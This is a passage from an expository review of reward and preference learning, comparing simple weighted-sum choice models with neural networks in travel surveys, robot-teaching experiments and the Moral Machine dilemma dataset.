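None of these cases reproduces the cup example, where tilt is missing from the features, because the logit and the network always received the same variables. A network trained on the arm's joint angles would have information that the weighted sum of two distances lacks. Its advantage could be larger than in these simulations, but it would also need more data to learn to calculate tilt from the angles.

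### The same comparison on a travel survey

Wang and colleagues then tested whether real choices show a similar pattern, using the 2017 National Household Travel Survey, which covers about 780,000 trips across the United States. The models predicted how and why people travelled, again from 20 or 50 variables. The researchers kept 10% of the trips for testing and trained the models on samples of 100 to 500,000.

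The logit predicted better at around 1,000 trips, and the network predicted better above 10,000. The logit had stopped improving by about 1,000 trips, while the network's error was still falling at 500,000. In the logit, the probability of driving rose almost in a straight line with distance, while in the network it rose and then levelled off. The levelling off makes sense if another five miles hardly influences a traveller who already has to drive 30.

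Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that a network needs at least 10,000 observations to outperform a logit in typical travel analysis. They didn't tune the network for small samples, and they say careful regularisation should improve it there, which would lower this threshold. Their logit also had no squares, logarithms or products, some of which an experienced modeller would normally try, and a better logit would raise the threshold. The figure is therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for this pair of models on this kind of data, but applying it to a robot or a chatbot would be risky.

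### Overtaking and converging

In these results, the sample size at the crossover point is quite different from the one at which more data stops noticeably improving the network, though the two are easy to confuse.

| Data | Network overtakes the logit | Network stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, true reward linear | Never | About 10,000 choices |
| Simulated, true reward with squares | At relatively small samples | 100,000 to 1,000,000 choices |
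| Travel survey | Between about 1,000 and 10,000 trips | Not by 500,000 trips |

The error decomposition explains why the network needs more data to converge than to overtake the logit. Suppose the network has no bias and variance c/n, where c is a constant, and the logit's variance is negligible. The network overtakes the logit when c/n equals the logit's squared bias b², which happens at n = c/b². It comes within a tolerance ε of the error floor at n = c/ε, which is b²/ε times as much data. If ε is a tenth of the logit's squared bias, the network needs ten times as much data to converge as to overtake. If its variance falls only as 1/√n, it needs a hundred times as much.

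A designer who adopts the network only after its curve flattens will therefore wait much too long. In the travel survey, that designer would still be using the logit at 500,000 trips, at least fifty times as many as the network needed to become the better predictor.

At the crossover point, the network's total error is by definition as large as the logit's, so its estimate of what people want can still be badly wrong. In the simulation with squared terms, the network predicted choices better than the logit long before its probability curves matched the true ones. Someone who only needs to predict which option a person will pick can switch to the network at the crossover, but finding out how much tilt a user tolerates at each height requires a sample size much closer to the point of convergence.

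### A linear reward against a Gaussian process

Few people would answer 10,000 questions to train a robot, so robotics researchers have looked for flexible models that need fewer answers. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model with no fixed formula for the reward. It estimates a new motion's reward from comparisons involving motions with similar feature values, on the assumption that their rewards are also similar. It also gives an uncertainty for each estimate, which grows with the new motion's distance from those already compared.

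The simulations tested the idea in two tasks. One was a driving task with four features: distance to the other car, speed, heading angle and distance to the nearest lane centre. In the other, a robot hit a falling capsule towards baskets, and the features were the capsule's greatest horizontal range and its number of flips. The simulated user's true reward was either a weighted sum of the features or a quadratic polynomial in them, with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each condition ran five times with different true rewards, and each model learned from up to 200 comparisons.

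At each step, each model selected the pair of motions with the highest expected information gain. This measure favors pairs for which the user's answer is hard to predict from the model but should be easy for the user to give. For testing, Bıyık and colleagues selected a varied set of motions, because most randomly generated ones were dull, with the car creeping back and forth or the robot missing the capsule. They recorded the simulated user's noise-free answers, so a model with the correct reward would score 100%.

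When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process reached the same accuracy within the 200 comparisons. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process was more accurate, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely from run to run because only some of the random quadratics were close to linear over the range of the test motions.

This matches the pattern that Wang and colleagues found, but with hundreds of comparisons instead of thousands or more. The small number of features explains much of the difference. Apart from the constant, a quadratic has 14 coefficients with four features and five with two, so 200 comparisons are plenty. Bıyık and colleagues assume a short feature list for computational reasons and warn that the method is slow with a long one.

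They also tested the two models with ten people who taught a real robot a version of mini-golf. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and these were the two features. Each person gave eight targets different scores, then answered 15 questions for each method and five randomly chosen test questions.

| Method | Test answers predicted | Rating of the robot's best shot (1 to 9) |
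|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

Ten people answered five test questions each, so the 12-point lead amounts to six of 50 answers. Bıyık and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The difference in ratings is clearer. The linear model and the Gaussian process with random questions predicted the same number of answers correctly, but people rated the linear model's best shot much lower. A weighted sum of speed and angle always has its maximum at a corner of the available range, so the robot hit the ball as far to one side as it could, at an extreme speed. If the person's favourite target was near the middle, no choice of weights would make the robot aim there. This fault barely affects prediction accuracy on a handful of random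 pairs, but it is obvious as soon as one searches for the best shot.

The same fault affected the linear model's queries. Because the model predicted that the best shots lay at the edges, its queries concentrated there and provided little evidence about the middle. These poorly chosen queries may explain some of its disadvantage. Training both models on the same comparisons would be a fairer test of the reward model alone.

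A Gaussian process is flexible only in how it uses the features on the designer's list, so it could not learn about the cup's tilt from the two distances either. Bıyık and colleagues say that someone still has to design the features, because a whole trajectory has too many dimensions for the method to use directly.

A designer may also prefer not to commit to either model in advance. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, suggests that the learner could keep updating the probability that the true reward is linear and use it to choose questions. If the reward is linear, such a learner might keep most of the linear model's early speed while still being able to abandon that model later.

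### Misspecified features in a simulated building

A wrong reward model does harm only if it leads to worse decisions. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) measured decisions directly in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, using a simulated building with eight heating zones. A leader program sets the insulation and airflow, and a follower program runs the heating and cooling according to its own reward, which the leader has no access to. The leader estimates that reward as a weighted sum of features, fitted to the follower's behaviour, and uses the estimate to predict how the follower would react to changes in the building.

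The follower's true reward penalises the squared temperature deviation in each zone, with weights from 0.1 to 30. Kusaka and colleagues then made the leader's features unsuitable in several ways. They made the true reward depend on products of temperatures in different zones while the leader could fit only squares. They fixed some of the leader's weights in advance, or gave it extra features that had no effect on the true reward. The table shows the leader's total return (closer to zero is better) ± one standard deviation across runs.

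| Condition | Leader's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 ± 0.9 |
| True reward has products, leader fits only squares | −128.4 ± 1.7 to −129.5 ± 2.3 |
| Three weights fixed at wrong values | −129.9 ± 1.9 |
| Two useless features added | −131.8 ± 1.6 |
| Five useless features added | −130.9 ± 1.0 |
| Three largest weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 ± 2.5 |
| Leader ignores how the follower will react | −153.2 |

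Missing products made no measurable difference, and useless features made the results worse by a point or two at most. Setting the three wrong weights to 1, when their true values were 8, 3 and 8, also did almost no harm. Kusaka and colleagues had picked the weights that the follower's behaviour revealed least about. Their method discards directions in which the data carry little information, so it made little use of those weights.

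Unexpectedly, fixing three weights at their true values hurt performance more than fixing three at wrong ones. Even more surprisingly, an idealised leader that knows the follower's true reward scored between −171.4 and −155.8 in the condition with products, far worse than the leader with the misspecified features. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. They argue that the true reward penalises one office so steeply that the exact gradients become enormous and the leader gets stuck in a poor solution, while the estimated reward is smoother and easier to optimise. The idealised leader improved when they reduced the steepest weight from 30 to 20 or 10, which supports this explanation. The same steepness may explain why fixing the largest weights at their true values was harmful.

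The leader's return is therefore a poor measure of misspecification bias, since a more accurate reward can lower it. The experiments also used few random seeds. The caption to these results lists three for the misspecified conditions and five for the reference curves, while the text lists five for every condition. With either number, differences of one or two points are within the noise.

Data were also abundant. The leader observed 100 episodes in each of 500 rounds to fit about a dozen weights, so estimation variance was unlikely to matter much, and adding five useless features should do almost no harm. With ten demonstrations from a person in a kitchen, the same five features could make the estimates much worse. The experiment also didn't include a model with learned features, so it can't be used to find the point where one approach starts to outperform the other. It shows that a misspecified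 reward can be good enough for a particular decision if the errors lie in directions that hardly affect that decision.

### The bias is the experimenter's choice

In all three sets of simulations, the experimenters decided how far the true reward would depart from the simple model. Wang and colleagues gave squared terms the same kind of weights as linear ones, and Bıyık and colleagues drew every coefficient of a polynomial from the same distribution. These are natural defaults, but neither is based on measurements of people.

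The choice of true reward largely determines the result. In the simulation with 20 variables and their squares, reducing the weights on the squares from 1 to 0.1 cuts the variance that the logit misses from 40 to 0.4, or from two-thirds of the total to about 2%. By the crossover formula, this hundredfold smaller bias means that the crossover requires at least a hundred times as much data, even though the logit, the network and the training method are unchanged. Choosing a model for a real person depends on which of the two cases that person resembles, and the simulation can't show which.

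The simulated choosers also followed the noise model that the learner assumed, and their preferences stayed fixed through hundreds or thousands of questions. A real user who gets tired or changes her mind would make the data noisier for both models, and might affect one more than the other.

Real choices can still give a lower bound on a simple model's bias. No model's expected loss can be below the noise floor, so if a simple model's loss has stopped falling with more data and a flexible model predicts better on the same held-out choices, the simple model's bias is at least the gap between their losses. In the travel survey, the gap between the logit and the network at 500,000 trips is such a bound, apart from sampling error in the test set. The logit's true bias could be considerably larger, because the network's error was still falling.

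## Experiments in which people teach robots

Someone teaching a robot may be willing to give ten demonstrations or answer a hundred questions. With so little data, estimation variance dominates. One possible solution follows from the crossover formula. In the earlier example, adding only the one feature that mattered began to help after about 40 comparisons instead of 8,000. Roboticists have therefore tried to keep the hand-chosen reward and learn only what it lacks.

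### Teaching a feature with traces

A demonstration has to teach a robot which features matter and how much each one matters at the same time. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) teach the two separately. They ask a person for feature traces, which are motions from a state where a feature is strong to a state where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. To teach tilt, she starts with the cup upside down and turns it upright.

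The procedure begins when the person pushes the arm and the known features explain the push poorly. The robot asks for several traces and uses them to train a small neural network that gives each state a feature value. Every earlier state on a trace should have a higher value than every later one, so the robot takes all pairs of states and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, with feature values in place of rewards. The model allows for moments when the person's hand drifts back towards the laptop.

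Ordering alone would leave the traces on different scales. For example, the network could give one trace values from 0.9 down to 0.6 and another values from 0.4 down to 0.1. Bobu and colleagues therefore pair starting states with starting states and end states with end states across traces, and train the network to treat each pair as a tie. If a trace can't start at the feature's maximum or end at its minimum, the person can rate its endpoints from 0 to 10.

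A trace of 39 states, the average in these experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces contain 7,410, plus 90 ties, which helps explain how so few traces can train a network with about 6,000 weights. But the pairs come from only 390 states on ten paths and overlap heavily, so they provide much less information than 7,410 separate comparisons would.

The robot then adds the new feature to the weighted sum with a weight of zero. It uses the earlier push that it couldn't explain to update that one weight by the usual rule for physical corrections, and plans a new motion. The bias falls because the reward can now depend on the laptop, and the variance stays manageable because the network only has to learn one property and the robot one new weight.

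An expert taught six features to a physical seven-joint robot arm. Bobu and colleagues then compared the learned feature values with the true ones at 10,000 states across the arm's full reach, many of them far from any trace. In an extended version published in 2022, they report that height above the table and closeness to the laptop needed only four traces. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more, and the network learned its general shape but not its details.

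The designer still had to choose the network's inputs. The 36 available inputs were 27 coordinates for the joints and objects and nine numbers for the rotation of the robot's hand. With so few traces, the network picked up accidental correlations between positions and rotations, so the main experiments trained each feature on only one of these two groups. An automatic rule for choosing the group was right in about 85% of trials, and the feature got worse when the rule was wrong. For the feature with two objects, cutting the inputs from 27 coordinates to the nine that mattered recovered the missing details. With feature traces, the designer does not have to write a formula for tilt, but knowing that tilt depends on rotation still helps a great deal.

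### Traces against demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to score states so that the demonstrated motions become probable under the noisily rational model. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features, the cup's tilt and one other, and lacked a third, which was closeness to the laptop, height above the table or closeness to the person. The true reward weighted the missing feature and the second known feature equally. It gave tilt no weight, to test whether the methods could ignore an irrelevant feature. Bobu and colleagues' method received up to ten traces and a push, and deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning received up to ten demonstrations.

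The rewards with a taught feature were closer to the true reward than the network's were at every amount of data. Their error fell steadily as traces were added, while the network's error showed no such trend and varied widely with the choice of demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues also used the learned rewards to plan motions between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, then scored the motions with the true reward. The motions planned with taught features scored better.

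The network could in principle represent the true reward, because its inputs included the positions of the arm and the objects along with the known features. Its error curve was flat because ten demonstrations were too few to distinguish that reward from the many others that fitted equally well, so the curve isn't evidence of misspecification bias.

Twelve people new to the method then taught three of the features, with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to those of an untrained network. The difference between experts and novices wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with 12 people that doesn't show that the two groups taught equally well. When Bobu and colleagues combined the novices' features with an expert's pushes, the rewards still had a lower error than the network trained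 on expert demonstrations.

The 2022 version also tested a harder problem, in which the robot started with no features. The person taught each feature with up to ten traces and then gave one, two or three demonstrations to set the weights.

| What the robot had to learn | Who taught the features | Result against the network trained on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert | Lower error |
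| One missing feature | Novices | Lower error |
| A whole reward with one feature | Expert | Equally good behaviour |
| A whole reward with two or three features | Expert | Lower error and better behaviour |
| A whole reward with one to three features | Novices | No reliable difference |

Errors in the taught features can explain the last row. Suppose each learned feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the true one, which leaves 19% of the true feature's variance unexplained. If the reward is an equally weighted sum of two uncorrelated features and the robot starts with an exact version of one, learning the other leaves 9.5% of the reward's variance unexplained. If the robot has to learn both, 19% is unexplained. More demonstrations would not remove this error, because they only adjust the weights. An inaccurate feature therefore biases the reward, and this bias may be little better than the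 variance the feature was supposed to avoid.

### How fair the comparison was

Traces and demonstrations are different kinds of evidence, so using ten of each doesn't make the comparison fair. To help the network, Bobu and colleagues gave it the known features as extra inputs and used demonstrations that averaged 61 states, more than the traces had. They also varied the start and goal positions, and recorded some demonstrations specifically to show the missing feature. In the comparison with novices, the network also had the advantage of expert demonstrations on the physical arm.

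The number of states is a poor measure of information, though. With a trace, the learner is told that it concerns a single feature, that this feature decreases along the path and that its values at the endpoints are extremes. A network trained on demonstrations has to learn all of this from the data. Traces also pass through places that a good demonstration avoids, such as the space directly above the laptop, which gave them an advantage on reward error because it is averaged over all reachable states. This objection applies less to the test of planned motions, which only scores what the robot would do.

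The true reward was also a weighted sum of the known features and the taught one, as the method assumes. If the user had instead minded the laptop only when the cup was high above it, a weighted sum of height and closeness to the laptop would have kept some bias, while the network could eventually have learned the interaction between the two.

The significance tests are less informative than their very small p-values suggest. The ten repetitions for each amount of data all drew on the same set of recordings, which had 20 demonstrations per task, so any two samples of ten demonstrations had five in common on average. The tests show that the result doesn't depend on which of these recordings the learner received, but they can't show how much it would change with another teacher.

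Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the network's weakness might disappear with more data. The curves stop at ten demonstrations, so they don't show whether or where a crossover occurs. Training the same network on both traces and demonstrations would have helped to separate the benefit of the extra information from that of the weighted sum.

It is also uncertain whether people can use traces when nobody tells them what to teach. The 12 participants were mostly young men, all with a technical background, and the experimenters described each feature to them in advance. A user who pushes the arm away because its motion makes her uncomfortable may not know which property she is objecting to. Bobu and colleagues cite comfort as an example of a feature that may be too abstract to teach this way.

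### Learning a feature from comparisons alone

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) learn a reward feature without requiring the person to know what the hand-coded features miss. Their reward for a simulated car on a three-lane road is a weighted sum of four hand-coded features and one learned feature. The hand-coded features measure how well the car stays near a lane centre, keeps its speed, points along the road and avoids another car. The learned feature is the output of a small neural network. They train the network and the weights together to predict which of two motions a driver prefers.

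Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 comparisons, 70 for training and 30 for validation, and then a standard set of 75 test questions. For each comparison, Katz and colleagues chose two sets of weights that were both plausible given the earlier answers but far apart, and showed the driver the best motion under each set. An earlier method, which chose questions to maximise the information gained, could produce a choice between crashing repeatedly and reversing off the road.

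The network has four inputs and 100 hidden units, with about 600 weights to fit from 70 training comparisons. Several choices kept it from overfitting badly. Katz and colleagues started with the weights they had already learned for the hand-coded features and adjusted them only occasionally. They also trained the network 40 times from different random starting points and kept the five versions that best predicted the validation answers. Additional learned features were redundant and improved the predictions little.

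The learned feature improved test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. With 75 test questions, a gain of 2% is only one or two answers, so the small gains mean little individually. The gains are more convincing as a group, because if the extra feature were as likely to hurt as to help, 14 or more drivers would improve in only about one in 2,000 such studies.

Drivers who gained little tended to be those whom the hand-coded features already predicted well, as expected if the gains came from reducing bias. The driver with no gain had the highest accuracy with the hand-coded features, so there was little bias to remove and the network could add little except variance. The effect on behaviour was worse than the accuracy suggests. For the other 14 drivers, the best motion under the new reward stayed on the road and avoided a collision, but for this driver it did not.

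One driver's learned feature shows which faults in the hand-coded features the network was correcting. It peaked sharply when the car pointed straight along the road, while the hand-coded heading feature, a sine, fell off gently on either side. The hand-coded feature had the wrong functional form, since a different function of the same sine could have produced the peak. The learned feature was also high just to the left of the other car. The hand-coded lane feature measured only the distance to the nearest lane centre, so it couldn't distinguish the left lane from the right. The network could supply this missing feature because its inputs included the car's position across the road.

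The network received only the distance between the two cars, so it could not learn whether this driver preferred to be ahead or behind. When Katz and colleagues added an input that showed whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the learned feature favoured being ahead. The extra input did not have the same effect for every driver. As with the arm, the network could learn the right feature only after the designer supplied the right inputs.

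The learned features also made the drivers' rewards more distinct. With the hand-coded features alone, the best motion was almost the same for everyone except a driver who had often chosen to go backwards, but with the learned feature it varied from driver to driver. Katz and colleagues present this as better personalisation, but the drivers didn't rate the resulting motions, and some of the variation could come from fitting 600 weights to 70 answers.

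### Asking which features mattered

People who choose between two options usually know why, so Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for the reason too. In one task, a person says which of two mushrooms she prefers, which has the better colour, smell and so on, and which features drove her overall choice. Training gives equal weight to answers about whole mushrooms and answers about single features. The tasks involve choosing mushrooms and flights, not controlling robots, but the method applies to any reward that is a weighted sum of listed features.

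"Pragmatic" refers here to what a listener can infer from what a speaker leaves out. If a person choosing between two mushrooms mentions only colour, Peng and colleagues infer that the other features didn't matter. They then swap the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keep the person's answer, which creates new comparisons without asking more questions. Each mushroom has six features, so the number of new comparisons depends strongly on how many features the person cares about.

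| Features that matter | Features to swap | New comparisons from one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 | Up to 31 |
| 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 | Up to 7 |
| 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

In simulations with error-free answers, Peng and colleagues measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the truly best option. The full method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning in all three conditions. As expected from the table, its advantage was largest when one feature mattered and smallest when all six did. When all six features matter, there is nothing to swap, so the remaining advantage should come from the answers about single features.

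The 31 new comparisons mainly show that five of the weights are close to zero, so they don't contain 31 times as much information. Their effect is much the same as reducing D in the crossover formula from six to one. The method therefore reduces variance and leaves the span unchanged. It can reduce bias only indirectly, by letting a designer who expects users to dismiss irrelevant features start with a longer list.

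The inference can also be wrong. Suppose the user prefers an upright cup carried high to a tipped cup carried low, and explains that the first one is upright. She also prefers the cup to be low, but tilt mattered more in this choice. Swapping the heights gives the learner a second comparison, in which the upright cup is low and the tipped cup is high, with the same answer. Together, the two comparisons suggest that height makes no difference. If she always names only the most important feature, the learner will give the others too little weight. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only the values that occur in a given pair, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

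They also tested the method on descriptions that people had written of simulated flight preferences, such as wanting few stops but a long layover. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions with eight features each, the method again needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning.

In a study with 36 people, three groups of 12 each answered a different type of question about mushrooms. The full method again did best, especially when few features mattered. Participants who rated every feature but didn't explain their choices found the task harder and took longer than those who only compared mushrooms. Participants who rated every feature and also explained their choices showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time, which is odd because they had more to do. With 12 people per group, chance differences between the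 groups could easily hide a real increase.

Peng and colleagues gave participants a reward function, rather than asking for their own preferences, and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so they knew exactly which features counted. Someone choosing by her own taste may misjudge what drove her decision. And if she explains that the cup was upright but the feature list omits tilt, her explanation won't match any listed feature, although it could alert the designer to the omission.

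### Correcting a hand-designed reward

Instead of adding a feature to a weighted sum, one can add a learned correction to the whole reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the reward as

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a)),

where s is the state, a is the action, r₀ is a fixed prior reward and r′ is a neural network trained on comparisons. The prior can be a designer's formula, program code written by a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. For a task such as pressing a button, the designer's formula penalises the distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal.

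The theory behind this resembles the shrinkage of new weights described earlier. Cao and colleagues treat the prior as a best guess and penalise the squared size of the correction, so that the learned reward departs from the guess only where the comparisons justify it. In practice they limit the correction to between −1 and 1 instead. Unlike the penalty, this limit doesn't pull the correction back to zero in states that no comparison covers. It also leaves some bias. They scale the prior to a standard deviation of 1, so the correction can reverse the order of two states only if their prior values are less than two standard deviations apart.

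Most of the tests used simulated robots and a program that answered comparisons according to the true reward. With all three kinds of prior, Cao and colleagues' method learned faster than PEBBLE, an existing method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. In the simulated arm tasks where the learner had exact object positions, the priors written by GPT-5 did best and those learned from 50 demonstrations did worst. When Cao and colleagues took a reward learned from demonstrations and retrained it directly on comparisons, the robot's success at pressing a button levelled off at 20%, but it reached 100% when they kept that reward fixed and learned a correction to it.

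Cao and colleagues also tried deliberately poor priors. Robots trained on a prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, but with the correction they reached 100%, even when the prior covered only the distance from the gripper to the object. With a prior that was zero everywhere, robots at first learned more slowly than with PEBBLE, because the researchers had left out PEBBLE's initial phase of unsupervised exploration. Random priors did little lasting harm.

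The method still reached 100% when the sign of the designer's formula (the prior) was reversed. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it only has to learn that lower values are better. A reversed prior still measures the relevant distances, so it resembles a good feature with the wrong weight. Reversing the prior is therefore a milder test than using one that ignores a property the user cares about, because the network would then have to learn that property from the raw state.

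These results relied on far more feedback than a person would normally give. The standard schedule for the arm tasks was 50 comparisons every 5,000 simulation steps, for a total of 5,000 over 500,000 steps. With a tenth of that, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the method with a designer's or language model's prior stayed at 85% or above. The priors learned from demonstrations worked less well with small batches of comparisons, because the demonstrations covered only a small part of the state space.

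Good priors also protected the robot from bad answers. The table gives success rates for pressing the button.

| Reward model | Noisy answers | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Designer's prior plus correction | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Language model's prior plus correction | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Prior from demonstrations plus correction | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

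The first column of results is not directly comparable with the other two because Cao and colleagues built on PEBBLE for the first, but used a different learning method and a longer training run for the two with wrong answers. Within each column, the prior makes a large difference, but the comparisons still matter. Raising the share of wrong answers from 10% to 15% roughly halved the success rate even with the two best priors.

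Five volunteers then supplied real answers for a window-opening task, with a budget of 400 comparisons. The prior again measured only the distance from the gripper to the object. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. However, the screen displayed each motion's total reward above the animation. The volunteers could follow these numbers when unsure, so their answers may have been more consistent than unaided preferences.

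Cao and colleagues also transferred controllers from simulation to a real arm. After 600,000 simulation steps, controllers trained with a prior picked up a block and moved it to a target in 85% of attempts, while those trained with PEBBLE never succeeded. In the simpler task of pushing a block, the success rates were 70% with the prior and 50% with PEBBLE, rising to 95% and 90% after 800,000 steps. A program generated all the answers from the true reward, so no person taught these controllers.

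A difference in success rates also doesn't measure the difference in reward error. The prior rewards the robot for approaching the block before anyone has answered a question. Without the prior, the robot may rarely touch the block, and little can be learned about how to pick it up from comparing two motions that both miss it.

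## Large datasets of human choices

The people who taught robots in these experiments answered a few hundred questions at most, too few to show whether a network would eventually have outperformed a short list of features. Psychologists can collect far more choices over the internet. Two of their datasets, one of moral dilemmas and one of gambles, are large enough for the learning curves to cross on real people's answers, as they did in the travel survey.

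### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is an online game in which players choose whom a driverless car will kill when it cannot spare everyone. Players in more than 200 countries have made roughly 40 million decisions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car either stays in its lane and hits one group of pedestrians or swerves and hits another. The groups can contain twenty types of character, including children, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. The pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally, or where there is no signal.

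The simple model gives each side of the road a value

v = Σᵢ uᵢlᵢ + Σₘ λₘfₘ,

where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side and uᵢ is the learned worth of one of them. Each fₘ is 1 if a moral principle applies to the side and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is the weight of that principle. Agrawal and colleagues included two principles, a penalty for a side that the car can spare only by swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. The choice between the two sides then follows the Bradley-Terry model, which here has 22 weights.

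The network's 42 inputs describe the dilemma completely: twenty counts for each side, the car's lane and the signal. It has three layers of 32 units and more than 3,000 weights. Unlike the simple model, it can assign different values to a girl on the left and a girl on the right, or make a girl's value depend on who is standing next to her.

For each sample size, Agrawal and colleagues drew five samples, trained the models on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest. No dilemma appeared in both parts, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising the popular answer. The simple model predicted well from small samples and hardly improved with larger ones. The network predicted poorly from small samples but kept improving as they grew, and eventually overtook the simple model.

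*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier conference paper on 12.5 million of the decisions, gives an idea of where this happens. The network improved until it levelled off above 100,000 decisions, where it outperformed the choice models. A network normally overtakes a simple model before it levels off, so 100,000 is a rough upper figure for the crossover.

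The crossover formula gives a similar answer. Agrawal and colleagues report a normalised Akaike information criterion, which combines a model's misfit with a penalty for its number of parameters, of 1.052 for the simple model and 0.999 for the network. With millions of decisions the penalty is negligible, so these numbers should be about twice the average cross-entropy loss. That puts the network's advantage at about 0.027 per decision. Fitting k weights to n choices adds roughly k/(2n) to the expected loss, so the loss added by the network's roughly 3,500 extra weights would cancel its advantage at around 66,000 decisions. Because this estimate relies on a parameter count, its agreement with the learning curves may be partly luck.

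Even with all this data, the network was only slightly more accurate than the simple model, correctly predicting 76.8% of decisions against 75.6%. But its advantage was concentrated in particular kinds of dilemma, and in some of them the simple model was badly wrong.

### Comparing the simple model with the network

The usual way to find out what a model lacks is to look at its largest errors. Agrawal and colleagues show why this works badly in a very large dataset. Let f(x) be the true tendency of people to choose one side in dilemma x, let y = f(x) + ε be the observed tendency, with noise of variance s², and let g(x) be the simple model's prediction. Then

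E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + s².

The first term on the right is what the researcher wants to find, and the second is noise. As the number of dilemmas grows, the largest errors increasingly consist of noise. If 100 players answer each dilemma and each is equally likely to choose either option, the observed share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest error from noise alone would be about 17 points among 1,000 dilemmas and about 25 among a million.

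Their alternative, scientific regret minimisation, compares the simple model with a network f̂ trained on the same data:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²].

This comparison replaces the noise term with the network's own errors. Agrawal and colleagues call the gaps between the two models smoothed residuals. These track the simple model's true errors more closely than the raw residuals do when the last two terms sum to less than s². In a simulation with a noisy polynomial, that happened once the network's error fell below the noise.

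Nobody can check this condition on real choices, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues use the crossover point as a stand-in and trust the network once it predicts better than the simple model. This compares the network's error with the simple model's bias instead of with the noise. One condition can hold without the other when thousands of people answer the same dilemma. With 2,541 players, for instance, an observed share of 30% has a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points, so the raw data are already a good guide.

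The middle term can also miss errors that both models share. If f̂ = g, the smoothed residuals are zero however wrong the models are. For example, neither model received the player's country, so comparing them could never show that country matters.

In the dilemma with the largest raw residual, the car was heading for four humans, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The simple model predicted that 11.5% of players would kill the humans and the network predicted 16.8%, but 99.4% of the 649 players did. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 closely similar dilemmas, in which only 11.3% to 25.5% of players killed the humans. They attribute the odd result to noise, but it can't be ordinary sampling noise, which would move the share by only a point or two with 649 players. A fault in the records for that dilemma seems more likely. The network largely ignored the odd result because it learns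 from similar dilemmas together, while a researcher who started from the raw residuals would have spent time trying to explain it.

The largest smoothed residuals had an obvious pattern. In one dilemma from the conference paper, a pregnant woman crosses illegally in front of the car and a cat crosses legally on the other side. About 78% of players saved the woman. The network predicted 80% and the simple model 41%.

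### Adding features until the gap closes

The simple model mispredicted this dilemma because it added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for making the car swerve, and the sum outweighed the difference in worth between a woman and a cat. Players seemed to follow a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of the crossing signal. A second group of large residuals suggested a similar rule in favour of the young.

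These were two of six contrasts the game's designers used to generate dilemmas, without telling the players. The others were male against female, fat against fit, high against low status, and more lives against fewer. Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the simple model as new features, refitted it and looked at the residuals again. They went through four rounds in total.

| Model | Accuracy | Normalised AIC |
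|---|---|---|
| Two moral principles only | 0.630 | 1.303 |
| Worth of characters only | 0.719 | 1.161 |
| Both (22 weights) | 0.756 | 1.052 |
| Round 1: six contrasts | 0.760 | 1.021 |
| Round 2: further contrasts, such as doctors against others | 0.764 | 1.019 |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 0.764 | 1.003 |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 0.768 | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.999 |

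The last two rounds combined contrasts with the signal and the car's lane, for example when the car is heading for humans crossing illegally and the alternative is to hit animals. Round 3 left accuracy unchanged but clearly improved the AIC, because it corrected the predicted probabilities without changing which side they favoured.

Agrawal and colleagues calculated an accuracy of 0.804 for predicting the choices in each dilemma by looking up what its players chose. They tested the lookup on the same data used to build it, so the figure overstates what any model could achieve on new dilemmas. For instance, a dilemma with only one recorded answer counts as perfectly predictable.

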